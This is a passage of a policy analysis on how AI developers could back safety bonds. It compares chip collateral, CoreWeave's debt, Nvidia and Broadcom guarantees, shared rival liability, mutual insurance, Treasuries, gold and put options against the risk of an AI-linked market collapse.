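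These gains came during a shortage, and rents can fall quickly. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 chip fell 31% in three weeks, from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to the German article *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026). Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reports that renting an H100 cost 88% less in September 2025 than in January 2024, a figure from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud bills.

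On 25 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rental prices for the B200 and B300, two of Nvidia's newest chips, by as much as 35%. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), a Vietnamese article, explains that the cut applied only to short rentals of small clusters, where quotes fell from about $15 an hour to $10–12. New Street Research, another analyst firm, denied that this was a collapse and said SpaceX was bringing small customers closer to the prices Anthropic and Google already paid.

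Market-wide figures support New Street. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports a B300 index price of $7.19 in late November, down 7% since the end of October but still 58% above a year earlier. SpaceX's reduced quotes were therefore well above the index. Chips also held their value far better than Nvidia's shares, which fell by almost half that autumn.

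Advertised prices can mislead a beneficiary. Waters (2026) reports in a newsletter that CoreWeave listed the H100 at $6.16 an hour on demand but about $2.46 for spare capacity. An index based on completed deals put the chip at $3.19. A regulator that valued chips from the on-demand price would therefore have counted them at almost twice what customers were paying.

Lenders reportedly became more cautious during the autumn. Waters cites Stanley Lee, who told Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that lenders had advanced 80% of a chip's value over the summer but now wanted to stop at 50% to 60%, which would raise their haircut from 20% to between 40% and 50%. A buyer of $10 billion of chips would then need $4 billion to $5 billion of its own money instead of $2 billion. This is one person's account of a private market, but there are other signs of caution. Nvidia's plan for $500 billion of chip financing,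 in which it would guarantee part of some loans, had not closed any loans by 13 November, according to a New York Times report that Waters cites.

Tighter lending is itself a risk for anyone holding chips as collateral. Most large buyers borrow to buy chips, so when lenders withdraw, the holder has fewer buyers to sell to.

### What CoreWeave's bonds can and can't show

In the autumn, CoreWeave's debt became a symbol of doubts about AI. By 14 October its bonds due in 2032 had fallen from 100 cents on the dollar to 75, according to Protos (2026). By late November, Waters reports, its 2031 bonds were yielding about 18%, and insuring $1 million of its debt against default cost a record $131,400 a year. A model from S&P Global Market Intelligence used that price to estimate a 68% chance of default within five years. The estimate is probably too high, because sellers of such insurance charge extra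 for taking on the risk. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%.

CoreWeave's bonds can lose a quarter of their value without its chips doing the same. The bonds are unsecured, so in a default their holders would get only what was left after the lenders with a claim on the chips had been repaid. Suppose a company has $50 billion of chips and owes $40 billion to lenders with a claim on them and $8 billion to bondholders. If the chips lose 10% of their value, the chip lenders can still be repaid in full, but the bondholders can recover only $5 billion, or 63 cents on the dollar. Bond prices can therefore fall much further than chip prices, and they can fall even when chips have lost no value, for example because the company's interest bill has grown too large. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter, four times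 its operating income.

According to Waters, Bloomberg reported in late November that Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG were arranging to lend CoreWeave $4.5 billion against chips held in escrow in Georgia and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's bonds were yielding 18%, but banks were still willing to lend to it provided that a third party held the chips and Meta paid for them.

Debt tied to particular data centres also fell, though in most cases by less than CoreWeave's bonds. In October Mint, citing the Financial Times, reported that debt on Hyperion, a Meta-backed project, was priced at just under 92 cents on the dollar, and debt on Microsoft's Project Excalibur at less than 88 cents. Some debt on an Oracle project in New Mexico sold at about 80 cents after delays in getting permits for its power supply, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Rising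 interest rates and the risk of late completion explain some of these falls. A completed data centre with a working power connection would probably hold its value better than the chips inside it, because it lasts longer and permits for new data centres are hard to get.

### A $10 billion pledge after three years

Suppose a developer pledges $10 billion of new chips as a safety bond, and a regulator calls the bond three years later, during a collapse. Other owners are selling too, so the regulator gets 40% less than the chips would normally fetch. The 40% is illustrative, but the B200's rental price fell 31% in June without any forced sale. The table assumes that chips lose the same amount of value each year until they are worth nothing.

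For comparison, the table includes a commercial lender that advanced $8 billion against identical chips. The borrower has repaid all but $3.2 billion.

| Assumed life of chips | Normal value after three years | Proceeds of a forced sale | Lender's loss | Shortfall on a $10bn safety bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $2.5bn | $1.5bn | $1.7bn | $8.5bn |
| 6 years | $5bn | $3bn | $0.2bn | $7bn |
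| 10 years | $7bn | $4.2bn | None | $5.8bn |

The lender does much better than the regulator in every row because its loan shrinks as the chips age. If it had advanced only 50%, it would be owed $2 billion and would lose $0.5 billion in the worst case. But the damage a developer's models could do doesn't shrink as its chips age. For a forced sale after three years to raise $10 billion, a developer would have to start with $67 billion of chips if they last four years, or $24 billion if they last ten.

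Annual top-ups would reduce the problem but would not cover the forced-sale discount. The top-ups would also have to grow, because the added chips lose value too. To keep the pledge at $10 billion under the four-year assumption, the developer would have to add about $2.5 billion of new chips after the first year, $3.1 billion after the second and $3.9 billion after the third.

A regulator that could wait might do better by renting out the chips. CafeF calculates that 50,000 H200 chips rented continuously at $5 an hour each would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. At $3 an hour they would bring in $1.3 billion, and electricity and staff costs would come out of that. But if a developer failed, the companies that had been renting it computing power would be looking for new customers too. Anthropic alone is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026.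 If Anthropic failed, SpaceX would have to compete with the regulator for customers for that capacity.

### Permission to use the chips

Chips also lose value if governments restrict who may use them, because they lose customers even though they work as well as before. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely in other countries. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* explains that data centres in places such as Singapore and Malaysia now need a licence to buy these chips if they provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers.

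*Banks chase risky chip loans* (Chuang and Liu) found in October that banks were growing more comfortable with chip-backed loans in Asia. After the US tightened its rules on remote access to chips from China, lenders put on hold a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to serve the Chinese firm ByteDance, and were reviewing a $6.6 billion loan for data centres whose customers included ByteDance, according to Freedom Bunker. Sellers also offered thousands of B300 chips to new buyers. Freedom Bunker says these chips were already in use, but Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* reports that two people told CNBC only that the chips appeared to have been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Because the chips may not have been used, the offers are weak evidence about the price of used chips.

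Rents fell only modestly because the owners could turn to American customers. After an AI disaster, the American government might itself restrict demand, and the chips' value would depend on how it did so. If it shut down only the responsible developer's models, rivals could rent that developer's chips at close to the normal price. If it stopped every developer from training new models, owners would have to find other uses for all the chips used for training, and rents could fall sharply. A ban on building new data centres could instead raise the value of finished ones, making them right-way collateral. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson told the New York Times that slower financing of new projects makes existing AI infrastructure "even more valuable", and a construction ban should have the same effect.

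After a disaster, a regulator that held chips could sell or rent them to other developers to raise money for victims. But this would help those developers build more powerful models when the regulator might want them to slow down.

In a breach without harm, neither problem has to arise. The chips would sell at the market price, adjusted for age, and seizing them would slow down the developer that broke its promise. That is an advantage over cash, which a rich developer could replace without delaying its next model. But developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, so they can't pledge it, and lenders often have first claim on the chips those companies own.

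### BP's oil as collateral

BP's response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how collateral can depend on government permission and still work. In June 2010, two months after the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, BP agreed with the White House to put $20 billion into a trust to pay for the damage. It paid the first $3 billion that August and promised the rest in instalments, secured by a royalty on oil and gas from several of its existing Gulf fields, including Thunder Horse and Atlantis. The royalty could not exceed $1.25 billion a quarter or $17 billion in total, the amount BP still owed.

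BP's shares lost more than half their value between April and June 2010, but the oil in its other fields still sold at the world price. Another company could have run the wells if BP had failed, and Shell already operated some of the fields. Existing wells could keep producing during the suspension of deepwater drilling, but the royalty BP had pledged would have paid nothing if the government had shut down production across the Gulf. The campaign group Public Citizen objected that the pledge gave the government a financial interest in BP's continued production in the Gulf. A regulator that rented out chips would have a similar interest in AI development.

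A developer could offer something similar by pledging a share of its income from models already on sale. That income would continue during a pause on training new models, as BP's production continued while drilling was suspended. But the fields BP pledged had not caused the spill, whereas a model already on sale could easily cause an AI disaster. The government might then shut that model down, cutting off the income meant to compensate the victims.

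BP finished paying into the trust in late 2012, ahead of schedule, so the trust never had to collect the royalty pledged to protect the victims. It is therefore unknown how much the oil would have raised if BP had gone bankrupt.

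## Do guarantees, insurance and industry pools avoid the problem?

A developer could also offer a third-party guarantee as a safety bond. A bank, an insurer, a chipmaker or a group of rivals would pay the beneficiary if the developer didn't. The beneficiary would then depend on the guarantor's finances instead of the developer's share price. A guarantee therefore removes wrong-way risk only if the guarantor can still pay after the event that ruined the developer.

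### What guarantees were worth in 2008

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. These contracts pay the buyer if a borrower defaults. About $78 billion of the debt consisted of securities backed largely by mortgages. Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. The main rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and it could not raise the cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the next day, and the government's total commitment later reached $182 billion.

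The banks that had bought protection on $62 billion of these securities lost nothing. They kept $35 billion in cash collateral from AIG, and a company financed mainly by the Federal Reserve bought the securities from them for the other $27 billion. But AIG had posted only $16.5 billion of the cash by the end of July, and much of the rest came from the rescue loan. Without a rescue, the banks would have had perhaps half of the cash, plus securities worth at most $27 billion, for a total of roughly 70 cents on the dollar.

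Bond insurers, which guarantee that bondholders will receive their interest and principal, got no comparable rescue. They had guaranteed about $2.4 trillion of debt, mostly municipal bonds that kept paying. Losses on a much smaller amount of mortgage debt ruined several insurers, and banks accepted whatever payment they could get to cancel the guarantees.

| Guarantor and buyer | Debt guaranteed | What the buyer received |
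|---|---|---|
| AIG, for its banks | $62bn | Full value, with government money |
| Ambac, for Citigroup | $1.4bn | $850m |
| XL Capital Assurance, for Merrill Lynch | $3.7bn | $500m, about half of what Merrill had thought the guarantees were worth |
| ACA, for all its banks | Over $60bn | $209m in cash, plus notes that might pay something later |

The banks still had the mortgage securities, so these sums don't measure their whole loss. Policyholders of another insurer, FGIC, waited until 2013 for a first payment of 17% of their claims.

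ACA had less than $500 million of capital behind its guarantees. That would have been enough if a few of the debts had gone bad at different times, but house prices fell across the country and the claims arrived together. The amount buyers recovered depended mostly on how much cash the guarantor had handed over beforehand and whether the government stepped in.

### Nvidia's guarantees

Chipmakers have started to guarantee AI debt. These guarantees protect lenders and landlords, so the victims of a disaster could not claim on them, but the guarantees show how a guarantor's finances can depend on a developer's.

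Most of the guarantees are residual-value guarantees, which make up the difference if equipment is worth less than a stated sum at a later date. Insider.gr's *Η αγορά ομολόγων ανησυχεί για «κρυφές» εγγυήσεις πιστώσεων ύψους 70 δισ. δολαρίων*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg story, describes an arrangement like the one in CoreWeave's loans, where a separate company owns the chips and sells them or rents them to someone else if the customer stops paying. The guarantor covers only what is still owed after that.

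Nvidia plans to offer such support in its $500 billion chip-financing scheme with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other firms. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, wrote that it might cover up to 25% of each investment, decided case by case. Suppose a customer defaults on a $10 billion chip purchase with $6 billion still owed, and Nvidia's limit is 25% of the purchase price. Nvidia pays nothing if the chips sell for $6 billion, but if they sell for $3 billion, it pays $2.5 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $0.5 billion. A 25% limit across the whole scheme would cap Nvidia's payments at $125 billion.

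When demand for computing power is weak, used chips are cheap and Nvidia sells fewer new ones. The seized chips also compete with its new products. Analysts at the credit research firm CreditSights, quoted by Insider.gr, say Nvidia is in effect selling a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price however far its value falls. In their view, the guarantee costs Nvidia almost nothing in a boom and matters most in a severe downturn, when customers default and equipment prices collapse.

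Nvidia has a larger commitment in Ohio, where OpenAI is to lease nine data-centre buildings from SB Energy for 20 years. Nvidia's exposure there could reach $105 billion, out of $118 billion for all its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect when its building is ready, and the first is due in the financial year that starts in January 2028, so none would pay out if OpenAI collapsed in 2027.

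Even later, payment would be slow. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) finds from the filings that OpenAI would have to default and notice periods would have to expire, after which Nvidia could check the claim and choose a remedy. The landlord may also sell a building but keep the right to Nvidia's payments, so a regulator that accepted such a building as collateral would need to make sure it also got the guarantee.

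Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion at its closing price on 20 November, so its $118 billion of guarantees equalled about 4% of its value. If its shares fell a further 80%, the guarantees would equal about 20%, which a company could still raise by borrowing or selling shares. But Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to suppliers and $102 billion to cloud services and data-centre leases, and Perera counts another $23 billion, mostly for investments in other companies. Together with the guarantees, these commitments total $633 billion, which is more than a year's revenue at the current rate.

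These sums fall due over many years, and Nvidia might renegotiate some of them. But Nvidia says data centres brought in 93% of its latest quarterly revenue, so most of the income it would use to pay comes from the market it is guaranteeing. It could probably honour its guarantees if one developer failed while the others kept buying chips, but this is much less certain if the whole sector collapsed.

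### Broadcom's guarantees

Broadcom makes custom AI chips with Google, and Anthropic uses them. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion to buy these chips and lease them to Anthropic. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* describes the main layers of the deal.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing? |
|---|---|---|---|
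| Senior notes sold to banks | $6bn | 1 point above US Treasuries | Yes |
| Senior notes sold to investors | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The Paypers describes Broadcom's promise as covering interest. Two Chinese articles with more detail, 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* and 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, describe a promise to cover the senior lenders' whole shortfall if Anthropic defaults and the chips don't sell for enough. Broadcom's filing put its exposure at up to $29 billion, which fits the second version. That exposure falls to zero over five years as the loans are repaid.

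Investors evidently value Broadcom's promise, since they accepted an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower on the larger senior layer than on the junior one. Part of that gap would exist without the promise, because junior lenders are paid last.

Broadcom could absorb a loss less easily than Nvidia. It had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in May, and S&P judged the guarantee slightly negative for its credit. In October it agreed to support a second deal for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, including about $43.5 billion of senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If Broadcom covers all of that senior debt, its guarantees for Anthropic could reach $72.5 billion. If Anthropic then failed with $70 billion of guaranteed debt outstanding and the chips sold for half that amount, Broadcom would owe $35 billion, almost twice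 its cash in May, just after losing one of its most important customers.

Broadcom could probably borrow the money if the trouble were limited to Anthropic. But it hopes to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity for AI laboratories by 2028. 张 reports that this could involve up to $700 billion of chips. The rating agency Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time. Each guarantee might look affordable on its own, as ACA's did, but one slump in AI could trigger all of them.

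By contrast, lenders can claim on the guarantee Meta gave for its Hyperion data centre only if Meta decides to leave its lease early. Meta would be paying for its own decision, so the guarantee doesn't give lenders a second company to collect from.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law requiring frontier developers to guarantee one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers help pay the policyholders of one that fails.

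The proposal gives each developer a reason to watch the others. Today a developer that discovers a cheap way to detect dangerous behaviour in models gains little by sharing it with a competitor. Under shared liability, sharing it would also reduce the developer's own expected liability if it made the competitor safer. Developers might agree on safety standards and outside audits, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so they could do this without legal risk.

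One objection is that developers would take more risks if rivals paid for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible developer has spent everything it has. He adds that developers already pass the damage they can't afford to the public, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object. But he notes that bankrupting a developer might destroy useful safety work or put its technology in worse hands. Rivals could instead pay earlier, as a loan that the responsible developer must repay.

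His article does not cover a disaster that lowers every developer's value. Suppose a disaster costs $400 billion and the responsible developer can pay $100 billion. Three rivals, worth $1 trillion, $600 billion and $200 billion, each owe $100 billion of the rest because they are equally risky under the formula. The table is based on the generous assumption that they can turn all their remaining value into cash.

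| Fall in rivals' value | Value of smallest rival | Paid by the three rivals | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200bn | $300bn | $400bn |
| 40% | $120bn | $300bn | $400bn |
| 80% | $40bn | $240bn | $340bn |
| 95% | $10bn | $90bn | $190bn |

Victims would get only $100 billion without the scheme, so it helps them even in the worst case. This is an advantage over a bond made of the responsible developer's shares.

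But the levy could ruin companies that did nothing wrong. After an 80% fall, the three rivals would be worth a combined $360 billion, and the levy would take two thirds of that. They would have to sell new shares during a market panic or cut spending, perhaps on safety. A government might well waive the payments to avoid a collapse, as coal regulators hesitated to demand better collateral from struggling mines. Friedman's formula adds to the problem because it charges developers according to risk, regardless of how much each could pay.

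The incentive to watch rivals weakens for the same reason. If a disaster elsewhere would cost a developer's shareholders 95% of their money, the levy can take only the remaining 5%. Friedman says the scheme could sit on top of commercial insurance, which could partly remedy this because insurance would pay some of the damage before rivals had to.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Developers could instead pay in advance through a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders that pays their claims from their premiums. Dattani et al. want a mutual to enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research. American nuclear power companies have used such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for decades.

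Trout's proposed mandate would also encourage a mutual, but would forbid developers from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by one company that insure only that company. A captive can pay for its owner's disaster only with the money it already holds, because an owner that has failed can't add more.

A mutual has the same weakness to the extent that it relies on collecting money after a disaster. Suppose five developers each pay it $2 billion a year, which it keeps in Treasury bills. After two years without claims it has $20 billion, ignoring interest, and a disaster then causes $50 billion of damage. The $20 billion is available whatever has happened to AI shares, but the other $30 billion would have to come from members whose shares had just fallen, including the one that caused the disaster. If the same disaster happened after five years without claims, the mutual could pay the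 whole bill from its savings.

Commercial insurers spread their risk over thousands of customers, but a mutual for frontier developers would have only a handful. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint whose contributors include insurers and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that traditional insurers can't supply most of the money. They also accept that no insurer could fully protect itself from a crash in AI investment, because even one with no AI customers would lose money on its own investments.

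One proposal is to use several layers, as American law does for nuclear accidents. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. The industry layer is mostly a promise to pay after an accident, so it resembles shared residual liability. But the law limits a reactor owner's payments to about $25 million per reactor each year, and people keep buying electricity after an accident, so the owners can probably keep paying. An AI developer's income might disappear much faster.

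A government could still pay after an AI crash because it can tax and borrow, although the crash would reduce its tax revenue. Trout and colleagues think a government should require security measures and charge premiums in return for its backing, since taxpayers would probably end up paying for a large disaster anyway. This backing would help victims, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless the premiums rose with the risk.

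### Banks and ordinary insurers

In a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the beneficiary, here a regulator, when the regulator presents certain documents, such as a certificate that a developer has broken a commitment. The bank then seeks repayment from the developer. The regulator doesn't have to sue anyone or sell anything, and it can usually collect even if the developer is bankrupt.

A letter of credit protects its holder only if the bank that issued it can pay. Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that had lent recklessly to oil and gas companies, failed in 1982 when the oil boom ended. Philadelphia Gear, a supplier that held a Penn Square letter of credit, argued that federal deposit insurance should cover it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the insurance did not, because the letter was not a deposit. A regulator that accepted an AI developer's letter of credit from a bank with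 too many AI loans could likewise be left with an uninsured claim on a failed bank if the AI industry declined.

Banks have lent to the AI industry. Oracle borrowed $38 billion from a group of banks in 2025 for two data-centre projects, and some of that debt has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar or less, according to The Business Times. At 90 cents, the whole loan would be worth $3.8 billion less than its face value. Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans in Anthropic's $63 billion deal, though arrangers often sell much of what they lend.

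None of these reports gives a total for the banking system, so the danger is hard to measure. If American banks held $500 billion of AI debt and lost 30% of it, for example, the loss would be $150 billion, about 6% of their roughly $2.4 trillion of capital. The system could absorb that, but a bank with an unusually large share of the debt might not be able to absorb its own losses. A letter of credit from a big bank with little AI lending would be much safer collateral than a chipmaker's promise.

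Insurers are exposed through both the AI debt they buy and the policies they write. The Business Times reports that virtually every major insurer has been buying AI debt, and Apollo's insurer, Athene, bought some of the notes that Broadcom backs. Mint's *Why Wall Street and Nvidia are building an exotic money pipeline* lists insurers among the intended buyers of debt from the $500 billion scheme. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers. An insurer that had also guaranteed the developer's bond could owe money on the guarantee and those policies at the same time.

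Insurers can also withdraw cover after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines because their loans required the cover. If a developer's bond were a one-year insurance policy, the insurer might pay for the first disaster and then refuse to renew, leaving the public without cover while other copies of the same model were still running.

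## Which assets would still be worth their face value?

A beneficiary can avoid depending on a guarantor by asking for assets whose value depends little on AI. The main candidates are cash, short-term and long-term US government debt, gold, a fund that tracks the whole share market, and options that pay when AI shares fall. The table compares four of them in earlier crises and in autumn 2026. The 2026 figures come from Bomey, Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* and Bloomberg's *Gold Rebounds as Tech Rout Spurs Shift to Havens, Treasury Rally* (2026).

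| Asset | 2008 | February to March 2020 | 2022 | October to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills | Gained about 2% | Little change | Gained about 1.5% | Little change |
| Long-dated Treasuries | Gained about 34% | Gained overall, but lost about 15% in nine days in March | Lost about 31% | Gained 2.6% in the week to 20 November |
| Gold | Fell 30% from March to October, then recovered | Fell 12% in ten days in March | Little change | Fell 9% in the week to 20 November |
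| S&P 500 shares | Fell 38% | Fell 34% | Fell 19% | Fell 11.6% |

### Cash and Treasury bills

Bank deposits above the insured limit are only as safe as the bank. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so fully insuring a $10 billion cash bond would mean spreading it across 40,000 banks, about nine times as many as the country has. When the lender IndyMac failed in July 2008, its depositors at first got back only half of what they held above the insured limit.

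The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how an AI collapse could put bank deposits at risk. Many of the bank's customers were technology start-ups, which drew down their deposits as investors stopped funding them. Depositors recovered everything only because the government chose to cover uninsured deposits.

Money at the Federal Reserve avoids this problem because a central bank can always create the dollars it owes. Ordinary companies can't open an account there, but the US Treasury keeps its cash at the Fed, so a federal regulator could deposit a firm's cash bond with the Treasury.

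A Treasury bill is a promise by the US government to pay a fixed sum within a year. At an interest rate of 4.5%, a three-month bill with a face value of $1,000 costs about $989, and the holder receives the full $1,000 whatever happens to AI companies. In late 2008 and March 2020, demand for bills pushed yields to around zero and briefly below it. A beneficiary selling bills then would have received slightly more than it expected, so bills are mildly right-way collateral in a panic.

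Bills could still fail if a disaster left the government unable or unwilling to pay. The closest recent example is the 2023 dispute over the federal debt limit, when bills due in early June briefly traded at yields of about 7%. Someone who sold a two-week bill at 7% instead of 5% would have lost less than 0.1% of its value. Inflation does more damage. In 2022, bills earned about 1.5% while consumer prices rose 6.5%, so a bond held in bills lost nearly 5% of its purchasing power.

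### Why long-term bonds are different

The same government issues 30-year bonds, but a holder who needs the money early has to sell them at the market price. That price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more interest. The next table shows how far prices would move if rates changed overnight. It starts from the yields that Asianet Newsable gives for 20 November, 4.95% on ten-year bonds and 5.33% on 30-year bonds.

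| Security | Rates fall 1 point | Rates rise 1 point | Rates rise 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month bill | +0.2% | −0.2% | −0.7% |
| Ten-year bond | +8% | −7% | −20% |
| 30-year bond | +17% | −13% | −33% |

Long-term bonds rose in value in 2008 because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to fight a recession, and fell in 2022 because it raised them to fight inflation. The 2022 losses contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which had put much of its depositors' money into these bonds.

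In October 2026, Treasuries made their biggest monthly gain in more than two years as investors moved out of AI shares, according to Bloomberg's *Treasuries Soar as Tech-Stock Selloff Lures Investors to Havens*. On 5 November, the main index of chip shares fell 8.8% and the ten-year yield slipped to about 4.85%.

But *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that the sell-off had essentially no effect on long-term yields over that week as a whole. Brooks blames the high yields on government deficits, which an AI crash would not fix. On 20 November, after AI shares had fallen much further, the ten-year yield was higher than it had been on 5 November. By 2 December it was 5.08%, and traders expected the Fed to raise rates the following week (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026). A ten-year bond bought on 5 November would have lost nearly 2% of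 its price by then.

Long bonds protect a beneficiary against an AI collapse that leads to lower interest rates. They offer much less protection if inflation or government debt keeps rates high while AI shares fall.

### Would advanced AI raise interest rates?

AI itself could be a reason for rates to rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. A simple version of the relationship is

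r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and ρ measures people's impatience. g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. m is the yearly chance of extinction.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. It rises to 6% if people come to expect either 5% growth or, with growth still at 2%, a 3% yearly chance of extinction. By the table above, that three-point rise would cut the price of a 30-year bond by about a third. Chow and his colleagues define transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year, so the effect could be much larger.

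Under this theory, long-term bond prices would fall if a disaster killed few people but persuaded investors that AI could kill everyone. A safety bond held in those assets would then lose value just as the victims needed the money.

Chow and his colleagues support the link between growth and rates with prices of inflation-linked bonds in four countries and inflation forecasts in 89. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which AI investment raises real rates by increasing the demand for capital, while longer lives lower them by increasing saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, someone who expected AI to invent expensive treatments for ageing might save more to buy them.

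The evidence from actual AI news is confusing. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines Treasury yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

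The simple theory predicts that bond yields would rise. In a standard model, the falls in yields mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations that allow for faster growth. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or AI may make the government's finances look sounder.

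*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the 2025 version of the earlier study to models that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero. Björkegren also points out that the original estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is a large effect for a few product launches.

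The evidence doesn't show that AI progress has raised long-term rates so far, and how rates respond to a model release is a poor guide to how they would respond to a disaster. A beneficiary that holds bills doesn't need to know whether long-term rates will rise, because its money comes back within months and it can reinvest at the new rate.

### Gold and a broad share index

Gold can fall in a crisis, although it has no issuer that can default and many people expect it to rise. Bloomberg reported that traders sold gold in November 2026 to cover their losses on technology shares, pushing it to a 14-month low in the week to 20 November. *Global Markets Call* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that gold also fell in the last week of October, while government bonds rose. Gold fell in 2008 and March 2020 too, when investors who needed cash sold whatever they could.

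Gold usually recovers from these sales, but a victims' fund may need to sell during them. Events unrelated to AI also move the price. Gold lost about a third of its value between late February 2026, when war broke out between the United States and Iran, and late November. A $10 billion pledge made before the war would by then have been worth about $6.7 billion.

A fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds shares in 500 large American companies, most of which don't sell AI. It lost much less than Nvidia's shares that autumn and recovered quickly. On 1 December the index was still up about 8% for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). But the largest AI companies are among its largest members. If AI-linked companies made up 40% of an index and lost 80% of their value in a disaster, and the other companies lost 10%, the index would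 fall 38%, as much as the S&P 500 did in 2008.

### Options that pay when AI shares fall

Put options can be strongly right-way collateral. A put lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price. By 20 November, Nvidia shares had fallen 47.5% from their record of 6 October, so the owner of a put with a strike price 20% below that record could have collected 27.5% of the record price.

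Suppose a fund of AI shares trades at $100, and one-year puts with a strike price of $70 cost $5 each. A developer spends $1 billion on 200 million of these puts for a safety bond. The table uses the same illustrative price falls as the earlier examples.

| Kind of call | Fund's price | Payout per put | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach without harm | $90 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Collapse | $40 | $30 | $6bn |
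| Disaster | $20 | $50 | $10bn |

The puts pay most in the disaster, but they are useless as a penalty for a breach that has done no damage. The developer also has to buy new ones every year, so after five quiet years it would have spent $5 billion and have nothing left. If it had posted $10 billion of Treasury bills instead, it would still own them and would have earned interest.

The price of new puts also rises in a panic. Reuters' *Nasdaq plunges 5% a day after Anthropic debut* (2026) reports that the VIX, a measure of S&P 500 option prices, rose 33% to 37 on 20 November. A developer whose puts expired that day would have had to pay much more to replace them, at a time when it might be short of cash.

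A put is worth something only if the seller can pay. A bank or hedge fund that sold these puts privately would owe $10 billion on the day of the disaster, when its other AI investments were also losing value, much as AIG owed its customers when mortgage debt collapsed. Puts traded on an exchange are safer because, in the United States, the Options Clearing Corporation takes over the seller's side of each trade and demands more collateral from sellers as their losses grow. But few investors trade puts that pay only after a very large fall, so a developer that tried to buy $1 billion of them every year would push up the price.

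The payout should go to the beneficiary or to a trust, not to the developer. If a bankrupt developer owned the puts outright, its creditors would share the $10 billion and the victims might get only a small part of it. If the developer survived, the money would cushion its shareholders against a disaster it had caused, which would make them less careful. A regulator that owned the puts would make money by frightening investors. An independent trustee with no say over safety decisions would be a better owner.

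### What catastrophe bonds held in 2008

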